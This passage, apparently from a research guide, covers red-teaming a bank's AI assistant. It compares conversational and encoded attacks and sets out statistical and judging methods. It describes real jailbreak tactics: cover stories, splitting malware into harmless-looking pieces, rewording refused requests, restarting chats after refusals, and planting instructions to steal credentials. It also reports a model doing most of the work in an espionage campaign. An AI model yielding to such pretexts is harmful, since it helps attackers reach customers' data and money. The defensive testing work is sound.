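| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. At a 1.4% success rate, 50 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some goals are much harder than others and attackers learn from failure.

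The headline rates don't separate single-turn from multi-turn attacks, or conversational attacks from encoded ones, so they can't show which kind succeeded more often. Developers also guard against weapons requests with particular care, so a model that resists nearly all of them may still break the bank's refund rule by granting a second refund.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November in which people attacked 26 models. Of 5.7 million messages, 2.8% broke a model, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, but they averaged about 133 breaks each, so an average over all attackers is a poor guide to what a skilled one could do.

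Attack costs vary just as much between vendors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300 in tests that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood.

A newer index may eventually help compare techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. One of its five components tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones.

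### Experiments that hold adaptation fixed

A fair comparison of the two kinds would change the form of the attack and keep its ability to adapt the same. Experiments more often vary only the ability to adapt, as in *Adaptive Adversaries*, where 15 adaptive rounds did far better than the first message alone. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads, and found that adaptive attacks did better than static ones against every type of defense it compared. A comparison that lets only one kind of attacker adapt therefore favors that kind.

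Technical attacks can adapt as well. *Babel* (2026) describes an attacker that adjusts both the method and the amount of obfuscation. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes one that learns which jailbreak to pick from a fixed list. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the learning method succeeded 67.2% of the time. A simpler procedure, which tried every jailbreak on a small sample, settled on an encoding that then succeeded 5.1% of the time. The researchers deliberately ordered the sample to mislead the simpler procedure, so the usual gap is probably smaller. A fixed encoding that looks useless by itself can still be one of many options for an attacker that learns.

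*CART* (2026) runs many strategies in the same adaptive loop and reports how often each one fails, but the strategies don't get equal chances. An early success leads the loop toward similar attacks, so a strategy may look weak because the loop tried it rarely, or only on hard goals. A fair comparison for the bank would give each strategy the same number of messages on the same goals.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It uses an attacker that never learns from the model's replies, and separately varies whether the request is in plain text or hidden in computer code and whether its wording stays fixed or changes between attempts. The researchers made 10,000 attempts for each combination on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many of 100 harmful goals succeeded at least once.

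Which attack succeeded more often depended on the defense. Against SAGE, which alters each prompt before the model sees it, hiding the request in code raised the number of goals achieved from 7 to 67, and varying the wording as well had no detectable effect. Against the filter Llama Guard 3, the wording mattered more. When the request was hidden in code, varying the wording raised the number of goals achieved from 13 to 57. Varied wording in plain text achieved 52, so hiding the request in code added little.

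Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and few bank customers could send 10,000 attempts. But the experiment shows that the same technique can be decisive against one defense and nearly useless against another, so even a perfect ranking of attacks on models without filters might be wrong for an assistant behind the bank's own filters.

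## What do sophisticated users try in practice?

In documented cases from 2025 and 2026, capable attackers mostly told the model a plausible story, split a job into ordinary-looking requests, or reworded a request it had refused. Encodings barely appear in these cases, although expert testers use them. This matters to the bank because Promptfoo's recommendation of Goblin for applications with more adversarial users could suggest that determined people favor exotic techniques.

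### Six resources an attacker may have

A user can be sophisticated in at least six ways: knowing techniques, having time for many attempts, using automation, having expertise in the subject, having many accounts, and knowing the application. Few people have all six advantages. For example, a former bank employee may know exactly which explanation gets a fee waived but nothing about jailbreaks, while a hobbyist who knows dozens of jailbreaks may be unaware that the bank has a yearly refund limit.

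| Resource | Hydra | Goblin |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of techniques | Mostly conversational | Mostly technical |
| Time and attempts | Ten turns per conversation by default | Same |
| Automation | Yes | Yes |
| Subject expertise | Whatever the attacker model knows | Same |
| Many accounts | Only if the tester arranges them | Same |
| Knowledge of the application | What the replies reveal or the tester supplies | Same |

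The two attackers differ only in the first row. If the bank adds Goblin because it expects sophisticated users, it covers more techniques but still hasn't tested against someone with 50 accounts or a former employee.

Technical skill may also matter less than people assume. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity on how concerning their use of AI was. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), as did the number of attack techniques an account used (r = 0.27). The highest-scoring accounts stood out because they used the model for hands-on work inside networks they had already broken into. However, the score doesn't measure how good people were at getting past refusals, and the study included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

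Gray Swan's public contest supports this, at least for chatbots. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top competitor on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first competition, in 2024, competitors broke some open models within minutes and usually broke the better-protected ones within about a day. The contest has since moved to AI agents, which competitors attack by planting instructions in web pages and forum posts. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that these attacks take significantly more technical expertise. The skill an attacker needs therefore depends on how the application takes in text. Customers type directly to the bank's assistant, so a persuasive amateur can attack it.

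Automation and extra accounts are easy to get. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hacking groups that used, or tried to use, publicly available software to register premium AI accounts automatically and to pool accounts from several providers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone activist who collected exposed API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model, and rotated between them so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI lets one person do work that used to take a skilled team.

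### Eight documented cases

Some attackers needed only a cover story. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked user who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the user had already compromised. Gemini declined, but it helped once the user claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legitimate hacking competition. The user then began many other requests with the same story, much as Hydra reuses a successful tactic in later tests. An Iranian group that had also met refusals posed as a student with a final project or as the author of a paper. Google points out that the contest questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant, so the attacker couldn't be identified from the wording alone.

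Other attackers asked for harmful code in parts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer instead asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. If Goblin splits a request, the target has to reassemble it, which gives the target a chance to refuse. In the malware case, no single reply contained the complete program, and a judge that scored the replies one by one could have passed them all.

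In the best-known case, the attackers combined a cover story with task splitting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Their software divided each intrusion into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic eventually detected the group because the activity was sustained.

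Users can get past a model's objections by rewording a request, without inventing a cover story. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the propagandist renamed them in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

A reworded request was also at the center of a dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users because of a reported jailbreak. The software blogger Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's evidence. Testers gave the model code with known flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and they took several manual steps to turn the result into scripts for testing the repairs.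 Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

A criminal seller known as Trim published a guide to getting past Claude's safeguards in March 2026, and by June was marketing a tool, running partly on Claude, for finding weaknesses in websites. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, a series from the security company Cato Networks, explains three of Trim's six techniques. In one, the user asks innocent professional questions before making the harmful request, as in Crescendo. In another, the user tells the model to consider only the structure of some code and ignore its purpose. In the third, a manual form of backtracking, the user deletes a refused chat, blames a lost connection, and tries a softer version of the request in a new chat. Trim claimed that restarting works in 90% of cases, but was building a reputation on a forum and had good reason to exaggerate.

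PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, comes closest to using an adversarial technique. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that its built-in instructions to Gemini set up a harmless persona and then pose a geometry problem about the positions of items on the phone's screen. Goblin might use a maths problem to disguise a request, but PromptSpy needs the coordinates to tap the screen, so the geometry may simply be the actual request.

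| Attacker | Tactics | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage group | Pretext and splitting | Anthropic's view of the group's Claude use |
| China-linked Gemini user | Pretext, after a refusal | Google's view of the conversations |
| Iranian group | Pretext, after refusals | Google's view of the conversations |
| Malware developer | Splitting, after refusals | OpenAI's view of the accounts; the assembly is an inference |
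| Propagandist | Rewording, after an objection | Anthropic's view of the account |
| Fable 5 testers | Rewording and manual steps | An expert who read the evidence |
| Trim | Escalation, narrowed task, restarts | The seller's own forum posts |
| PromptSpy | Pretext and a maths task | Instructions found in the program |

None of these accounts mentions an encoded prompt, although one of the three techniques that Maor doesn't explain could involve encoding.

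### Do skilled attackers prefer encodings?

The eight cases suggest that skilled attackers often don't need encodings. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) single out attackers' habits of splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces and inventing cover stories. They work for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, so they see many attempts, but they don't say how common either habit is.

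The best counterevidence is the collection of jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues studied, which came mostly from skilled testers and relies heavily on ciphers.

One plausible explanation is that attackers choose tactics to fit whatever is blocking them. The testers faced safeguards built to catch forbidden content, which a cipher hides. The hackers mostly wanted help with tasks that security professionals also perform, so the model's decision depended on who seemed to be asking and why. A cipher doesn't make such a request look legitimate, and may make it look more suspicious. If this is right, the bank can predict likely tactics better from its own defenses than from its attackers' skill. For example, people have a reason to try encodings against a strict input filter, and to tell hardship stories to an assistant that makes exceptions for hardship.

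The cases can't show how common each tactic is. They are not a systematic sample, and a search aimed at encoded attacks might turn up more. There are also several reasons why encoded attacks might be missing from threat reports:

- A filter may block an encoded message before anyone reads it, and an attempt that produces nothing gives investigators little to follow up.
- Investigators can only describe what they recognize, and an encoded message that gets through may look like noise in a log.
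- AI companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are notable and novel rather than typical.
- People who run an open model on their own hardware never appear in a provider's records.

Competitions are biased differently, because they pay for whatever the organizer wants to study and can reward unusual tactics that a thief would find too much trouble. Kahn's article also describes the competitors' backgrounds but not their winning messages. The lawyer's success therefore shows that a technical career isn't necessary, but we can't tell which tactics worked.

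Guru and colleagues report that 64.7% of the accounts they studied used obfuscation, which here means hiding malicious files from security software, not disguising prompts.

### An attacker who wants the bank's data can't go elsewhere

Most of these attackers wanted a general-purpose model to do work for them, and could switch models if one refused. Trim's guide listed alternatives for when Claude refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Switching can help a great deal. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. The most permissive, an open model, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of the prompts, while the two best closed models did so for less than 1%.

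A skilled criminal who wants instructions for a crime therefore has little reason to struggle with a bank's customer-service assistant. But only the bank has a stranger's transactions, so an attacker who wants those has to deal with this assistant and has a reason to keep trying. That makes persistence, extra accounts and inside knowledge more useful to this attacker than to someone who can switch to another model.

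Reports of attacks on deployed AI applications are closer to the bank's situation, but they are newer. In February, Google (2026) reported that it had not yet seen advanced persistent threat groups, which are usually state-backed, directly attack AI products. By September, Anthropic had described a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system to extract the credentials it held. The criminal then used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. Anthropic's account doesn't specify whether the planted instructions were plain or encoded. Either way, if several banks buy their assistants from one supplier, an attacker who finds a method that works on one could use it against the others within days.

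### Four levels of exposure

The level of sophistication the bank should expect depends on who can reach the assistant and what they could gain. The table sets out four levels. The warning signs are inferred from the cases above and have no tested thresholds, so the bank would have to compare them with its own normal traffic.

| Level | What to expect | Signs in the logs that it belongs one level higher |
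|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Few, traceable accounts; excellent knowledge of the bank's rules | Logins from former employees' accounts or unknown devices; customers' emails or documents pasted into prompts |
| Verified customers | Usually one account per person; real but limited knowledge of the rules | Several accounts sharing a device or sending near-identical messages; new accounts that do no banking and only question the assistant |
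| Anonymous public | Unlimited new chats; curiosity and copied jailbreaks | Attempts that name real customers, internal tools or exact refund limits; refused requests returning in softer form across many chats; messages at machine speed |
| Public and worth attacking for money | All six resources, possibly shared among several people | Already the highest level |

Pasted text matters at the first level because outsiders can use it to reach the assistant. A customer who can't open the staff assistant can still put instructions for it in an email that an employee then asks the assistant to summarize.

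At the second level, a login limits attackers only while each account is used by the person it names. Anthropic observed that when an attacker uses stolen AI credentials, the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner. The same would be true of a hijacked bank account, which would also have years of normal behavior on record. A rise in reported account takeovers is therefore a reason to treat verified customers more like the anonymous public.

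The bank's assistant is at the second level because its customers log in, but it can issue refunds and look up records that criminals would pay for. If its logs show targeted, coordinated attempts, it should go straight to the fourth level. Money leaving the bank is stronger evidence than any message. For example, refunds might rise without a matching rise in late fees, or the same few explanations might appear in many successful claims.

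A single suspicious conversation shouldn't move the assistant up a level, because a customer in real difficulty may also repeat a refused request in softer words from a new chat. OpenAI handles similar ambiguity by looking at patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges. The bank would do this by linking chats by account, device and wording, then checking whether many supposedly unrelated people are making the same request.

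The logs also have to include the messages that the filters blocked. If the bank keeps only the conversations that reached the model, its records will leave out encoded attempts for the same reason the threat reports may, and the assistant will look less exposed than it is. The bank should store each blocked message in its original form, with a decoded version where possible, and remove personal data it doesn't need.

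A lack of suspicious activity in the logs is a poor reason alone to move the assistant down a level, because a careful attacker may spread out requests so that they look like ordinary traffic. A better reason is that an attacker now has less to steal, for instance because the refund tool enforces the yearly limit and the lookup tool returns only the customer's own records.

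## How can the results of the two be compared fairly?

A fair comparison gives both kinds of attacker the same chances and counts their successes in the same way. Otherwise, one may look stronger only because of the test conditions. *MT-JailBench* tested five natural-language attackers on the same 159 harmful goals, first with each attacker's original budget and judge, then with stricter rules. The table shows the ASR, here the share of goals achieved, against GPT-4o.

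| Attacker | Own budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges agree | Equal budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. The original budgets allowed up to 50 messages to the target, and the equal budget allowed ten. The smaller budget lowered ActorBreaker's result about as much as the stricter judging did, while Foot-in-the-Door's result fell entirely because of the stricter judging.

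### Six things to hold equal

If the bank compares Hydra with Goblin, it should match six settings:

| Setting | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Goals | One attacker gets the easier targets |
| Attacker model | The better writer wins, whatever its technique |
| Calls to the target | One attacker gets more tries |
| Adaptivity | Only one attacker learns from refusals, or from earlier tests |
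| Stopping rule | One attacker keeps adding breaches after its first success |
| Judge | The same reply counts as a breach for one attacker only |

The choice of attacker model can greatly affect the results. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three models attacked the same targets with the same program. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. An attacker model may also refuse to write some attacks, perhaps more often for one kind than the other. The bank should count those refusals separately, because an unsent attack provides no evidence about the target.

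A limit on turns doesn't necessarily limit calls to the target, because the program may delete turns and try again. Novikova and colleagues capped every attacker at 20 messages per run, including deleted ones. Counting only the surviving turns would have missed about half of R³'s messages.

Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a comparison in which a new method scored 89% with 392 tries per goal, while its rival scored 31% with one. They also sent a set of harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but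 a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should at least beat 50 tries at the plain request.

### Messages, conversations and goals

The same results can produce very different success rates depending on what the tester divides by. In the main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attackers succeeded 108 times in 945 runs, sending 13,189 messages in total. Each run allowed up to 15 attempts at one scenario. The success rate was 0.8% per message and 11.4% per run. The attackers succeeded at least once on 15 of the 21 scenarios, or 71%.

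These are the revised paper's figures. It gives success rates of 7.9–16.8% for the three targets, slightly below the 8.3–19.0% in the conference version.

The rate per goal shows how many of the bank's rules an attacker can break at all. The rate per conversation estimates how often one determined customer would succeed in one sitting. The rate per message helps estimate the number of breaches from a given volume of hostile traffic, but it is a poor way to compare attackers because it depends heavily on the stopping rule. An attacker that succeeds with its second message and stops has a rate of 50%. If it continues to ten messages without another success, its rate is 10%, although it found the same weakness.

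Even a rate per conversation needs care when one conversation can contain several attacks, as in Cisco's data.

### From one try to many

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 3% success rate and ten tries, this gives 1 − 0.97^10, or 26.3%.

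But the bank can't apply the formula to an average over different goals. Suppose 10 of its 100 goals each fail 30% of the time and the other 90 never fail. The average is still 3%. After ten tries, each of the ten weak goals has failed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97.2%, so the bank should expect about 9.7 of its 100 goals to fail. Applying the formula to the 3% average would give 26.3. More tries would hardly change the result, because only ten goals can fail.

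Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect when they varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. On average, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An attacker that succeeds rarely on many goals can therefore overtake one that succeeds often on a few, just because the tester allows more tries.

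When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) changed the number and arrangement of attempts in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, they found such a reversal between an attack that nests the request inside a fiction and one that rewrites it. The bank should therefore plot the share of goals each attacker has breached after one, three, five and ten attempts. If the curves cross, which attacker is better depends on the number of attempts. If a curve is still rising at the last attempt, as it was after 15 in *Adaptive Adversaries*, more attempts would probably breach more goals.

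### A clean result has a margin too

Suppose Goblin makes 100 independent tries at one goal and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 4.8% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Because that is below 5%, the bank can rule out a rate of 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not 2.9%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of tries. To get the limit down to 0.3%, the bank would need about 1,000 tries with no successes.

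The tries also have to be independent, and often they aren't. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest against a simulated bank's payment agent. It tested 14 models, with and without software that checked each transfer against the bank's policy. Uchibeke's company makes this kind of software. At the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, none of the 69,297 replays with the check sent money to a forbidden recipient.

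Those replays came from only 790 contest sessions, and attacks from one session tend to resemble each other, so Uchibeke applied the rule of three to the sessions. This gave an upper limit of 0.38% on the true rate, almost 90 times the 0.0043% it would be if all the replays were independent. The results without the check support this caution, since 67 of the 140 replays that sent money to a forbidden recipient came from a single session.

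The bank faces the same problem if it runs ten conversations on each of ten goals. Those 100 conversations provide less information than 100 independent tries would, especially if Hydra or Goblin carries tactics from one test to the next.

### Does conversation add anything beyond retrying?

A ten-turn conversation gives an attacker up to ten chances, so it might beat a single message just by allowing more attempts. Novikova and colleagues respond to a 2025 workshop paper, *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, which they say argues that repeated sampling may largely explain multi-turn jailbreaks.

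Novikova and colleagues' results are hard to explain by repetition alone. R³ did much worse with the same number of messages when it couldn't remember why earlier ones had failed. With GPT-4o as the target, a single run of R³ with at most 20 messages achieved 24.4% of the HarmBench goals, while the best rival achieved 15.6% with five runs and up to 100 messages. However, the rivals were multi-turn attackers too, and the researchers leave a comparison with repeated single messages to future work. Their results therefore show the value of memory more clearly than the value of conversation.

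*Adaptive Adversaries* comes closer to separating the two, because its attacker adapts while the target starts afresh each time. In a control experiment on three scenarios with 15 attempts per run, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those without this history succeeded in none. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the gap is large even without them.

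A second experiment also gave the target memory, as it would have in a real conversation. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, with 54 runs in each condition. When the researchers also told the attacker that it was in a continuing conversation, the rate was 14.8%. So conversation made these attacks less successful, perhaps because the target could detect a pattern in the attempts. But all the runs used Opus as the attacker and covered only three scenarios. In two of those, the attacker tampered with a document instead of trying to persuade the target, so the result may not apply to gradual persuasion.

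Uchibeke tested the effect of conversation in another way, by replaying each attacker's final message alone and then the attacker's full sequence of messages. Without the software check, the final messages alone produced 10 forbidden transfers and the full sequences produced 130. Nearly all of the increase came from attacks that included fake output from the bank's own recipient check. Seven of the 14 models paid a forbidden recipient after receiving it. Across all other categories of attack, the count rose only from 9 to 18, in a similar number of replays. The replayed messages couldn't adapt to the new models' replies, so a live attacker might gain more from conversation.

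Other studies have mixed results. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that success rose with the number of turns when each method had one attempt per goal, but one attempt at a six-turn conversation sends six messages. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that the better method depended on the task and the target model, although later turns always exposed some failures that the first turn had missed. Extra history can also make an attack less effective. When Wei and colleagues restarted failed X-Teaming attacks from their best point, keeping the full history up to that point raised the ASR by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 17.4 points when they kept only the messages needed to reach it. Finding those messages takes extra calls to the target, and an equal-budget comparison would have to count them.

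Adaptation, then, has clear support as an advantage over blind repetition. Conversation helps some attacks and hinders others. The bank can measure both effects on its own assistant by giving each goal 30 messages in each of three arrangements:

- 30 new chats, with each message written without sight of the others
- 30 new chats, with each message written in the light of earlier replies
- three conversations of ten messages, also written in the light of earlier replies

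The difference between the first two arrangements measures the effect of adaptation, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of conversation. Running all three with both kinds of attacker would also show whether conversation helps encodings and puzzles as much as it helps persuasion.

### Comparing the attackers goal by goal

Suppose the bank has matched the budgets and run both kinds of attacker on the same 100 goals. These results are invented:

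| | Techniques succeed | Techniques fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language succeeds | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Natural language fails | 3 | 79 | 82 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The natural-language attacker breached 18 goals and the adversarial-technique attacker breached 7. The bank can check whether chance could explain the gap with McNemar's test, a paired test that ignores the 83 goals on which the attackers had the same result and uses only the 17 on which they differed. The natural-language attacker breached 14 of those 17, and the adversarial-technique attacker breached the other 3. If the attackers were equally effective, each of the 17 goals would be equally likely to be breached by either one, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1.3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the natural-language attacker breaches more of these goals.

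That doesn't settle whether to keep the other attacker. Without it, the bank would have missed 3 of the 21 goals that it now knows are vulnerable. The test gives every goal the same weight, but if one of those three exposes every customer's transactions and the other 18 are small refunds, the weaker attacker made the most important discovery.

It also treats the goals as independent. If the 14 include ten versions of the same refund request, the bank has found closer to five weaknesses than 14, and the 1.3% is much too small.

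The test also doesn't compare the second attacker with a repeat of the first. Attackers are partly random, so another natural-language run might also breach three new goals. If it did, the bank would have no evidence that techniques add anything beyond extra tries. For example, *Adaptive Adversaries* reports that three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model alone (slightly more in the conference version), but the three had triple the budget. The bank should run each attacker twice, so that it can compare two natural-language runs, two technique runs and one of each on the same total budget.

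Totals alone would not show this kind of disagreement. When Uchibeke matched 68,970 replays with and without the software check, the models requested a payment in 25,420 replays with the check and 25,362 without it. But in 639 pairs they requested a payment only with the check, and in 581 only without it. Two attackers with identical success rates could likewise be succeeding on different goals.

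### How a judge can favor one kind

Using the same judge for both attackers doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the judge may make more mistakes on one kind of reply. Chouldechova and colleagues express the rate that a tester should expect to measure as:

measured rate = (share of real breaches caught × true rate) + (share of safe replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the natural-language and adversarial-technique attackers both truly succeed 10% of the time, but the first gets replies in plain English and the second gets encoded ones. If the judge catches 90% of breaches in plain English and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, the measured success rate is 13.5%. If it catches only 40% of breaches in encoded replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the measured rate is 4.9%. The judge's errors alone would make the natural-language attacker look almost three times as effective.

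Encoded and garbled replies can cause judging errors in either direction. A common reply to an encoded request is to repeat the encoded text. The refusal judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* counted these echoes as refusals, as its instructions required. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports nearly the opposite for a safety filter used as a judge. When a request was hidden in computer code, the filter flagged the exchange as harmful because the reply repeated the request, even if the target had added nothing harmful. Echoed replies could therefore make Goblin look useless under one judge and highly effective under the other.

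Simple judges are especially unreliable here. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks in languages that are rare in training data. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that searched for keywords and 2.7% with a language model that scored the content of the replies. A keyword judge looks for familiar refusal phrases, so it probably counted confused replies and refusals in other languages as breaches. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a judge that flagged replies containing only a marker for unknown text or the end of a reply.

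Natural-language attacks create a different problem because they produce replies that refuse and then comply. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) added only a refusal sentence before harmful text, and this changed the verdicts of three language-model judges from harmful to safe between 39% and 88% of the time. AI4I's researcher found the same kind of reply in real breaches of Fable 5.1, so a judge with this weakness would underestimate how often persuasion works.

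A judge's average accuracy doesn't show these differences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. On direct requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for replies from a Gemma model. Accuracy also varied considerably between attack types. Replies to plain requests can be hard to judge too, so the bank shouldn't assume that only the encoded half of its results needs checking.

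Better instructions can help the judge make fewer errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that breaking a harmful request into smaller criteria and scoring the reply on each reduced false alarms to 5.8% on one dataset and 3.9% on another. For encoded tests, the bank should also decode each reply before judging it and show the judge the goal in plain words. A panel like AI4I's can outvote one erratic judge, but it can't correct a mistake that most of its members make.

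People should then label a sample of replies to each kind of attacker, without knowing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include replies the judge marked safe, or the bank won't learn how many breaches the judge missed. With separate error rates for the two kinds of attacker, the bank can work backward through the formula to estimate the true breach rates. In the example above, both 13.5% and 4.9% would convert back to 10%.

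For actions, the bank can avoid most of this by checking its own records. Uchibeke checked two model judges against a log of the simulated bank's transfers. One judge missed 0.9% of the confirmed failures, and the other missed 35.6%.

Software checks on text are less dependable. *Adaptive Adversaries* used checks that ignored some text near a refusal, so they missed some real disclosures. A broader search of the same transcripts raised the count of successes from 108 to 152, though some of the added ones only repeated text the attacker had supplied. Neither search could decode encoded text in general. If Goblin persuaded the bank's assistant to reveal an account number in cipher, a check for the plain number would record a successful defense.

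### Counting the customers who get refused

An assistant that refuses everything would defeat both attackers, so the bank also needs harmless control messages that resemble the attacks but should get an answer.

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 tests models on both harmful requests and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Its score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. This first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out data privacy, where the right answer depends on context. A good score therefore wouldn't show that a model can protect a stranger's transactions, but the bank can copy the method.

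For natural-language attacks, the controls should include customers who really are in financial difficulty, who manage a relative's account with permission, or who ask again after a refusal. For adversarial techniques, they should include legitimate encoded text, such as a pasted web link full of percent signs and digits, part of an email whose attachment appears as Base64, or an error message from the bank's app. They should also include customers who write in mixed alphabets or ask for help with a budgeting puzzle. The bank should mix these messages in with the attacks so that the judge can't tell from a message's position whether it is harmless.

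Suppose a new filter reduces the number of goals that Goblin breaches from 7 in 100 to 1, but lowers the share of legitimate encoded messages that get an answer from 98% to 40%. If safety counts twice as much as helpfulness, the bank's score falls from 94.7 to 79.3. If safety counts ten times as much, the score rises slightly, from 93.5 to 93.6. Because the choice of weights determines whether the filter looks like a mistake, the bank should choose them before it sees the results. It should also report the share of goals breached and the share of legitimate messages answered separately for each kind of attack, because a combined score could hide that a filter stops encoded attacks but also blocks customers who paste links.

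Retries can also inflate scores on harmless messages. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a competition in which defenses had up to three chances to give a helpful answer on each harmless topic, with a new question after each failure. For the median team, the share of topics answered helpfully rose from 96.6% on the first try to 99.1% with retries. One team's share rose from 70.8% to 89.6%. A refused customer may not ask again, so the bank should score only the first reply to each harmless message, even where it gives the attackers ten tries.

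## How should a test suite combine them?

For most applications, a natural-language attacker should cover every goal. An adversarial-technique attacker should cover the goals that would do the most damage if achieved and those that depend on a filter. Toolmakers' advice differs, but less than it first appears.

### What the toolmakers recommend

Promptfoo says most users need only two strategies, Meta for single-turn attacks and Hydra for multi-turn ones, because they succeed most often. But its own best-practices guide instead lists three other single-turn strategies, plus Crescendo and GOAT if the target keeps track of the conversation.

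Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* recommends running several strategies and comparing the results, because no reliable rule links a type of risk to the strategy that will expose it. This is partly because the toolkit's attacker models receive the goal as ordinary text and don't specialize, so the risk category mainly changes what the judge counts as a breach. A tester who is unsure can start with one multi-turn strategy and one scripted one.

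Praetorian's *Augustus v0.0.9* (2026) suggests starting with Crescendo, then choosing the next technique based on how the target behaves. It suggests GOAT for speed, Hydra for targets that refuse often, and a casual, curious persona for targets that are good at spotting hostile messages.

Strands says the type of harm doesn't predict which attack will work. Praetorian's advice depends on how the target responds, which a tester learns only by attacking it. The bank can follow both by running a small mix of attacks, then shifting its budget according to the results.

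*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) supports this approach. The researchers ranked 30 published attacks by their success on one set of harmful requests, then allowed up to five attempts at each request in a different set. Against GPT-5.2 with no added defense, trying the attacks in ranked order succeeded on 77% of requests. When the researchers added defenses, the ranking became less reliable, and feedback from earlier requests to the same target was especially useful. A vendor's published success rates are therefore a reasonable place to start, but the bank should soon replace them with its own results.

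### Preparing the goals and the target

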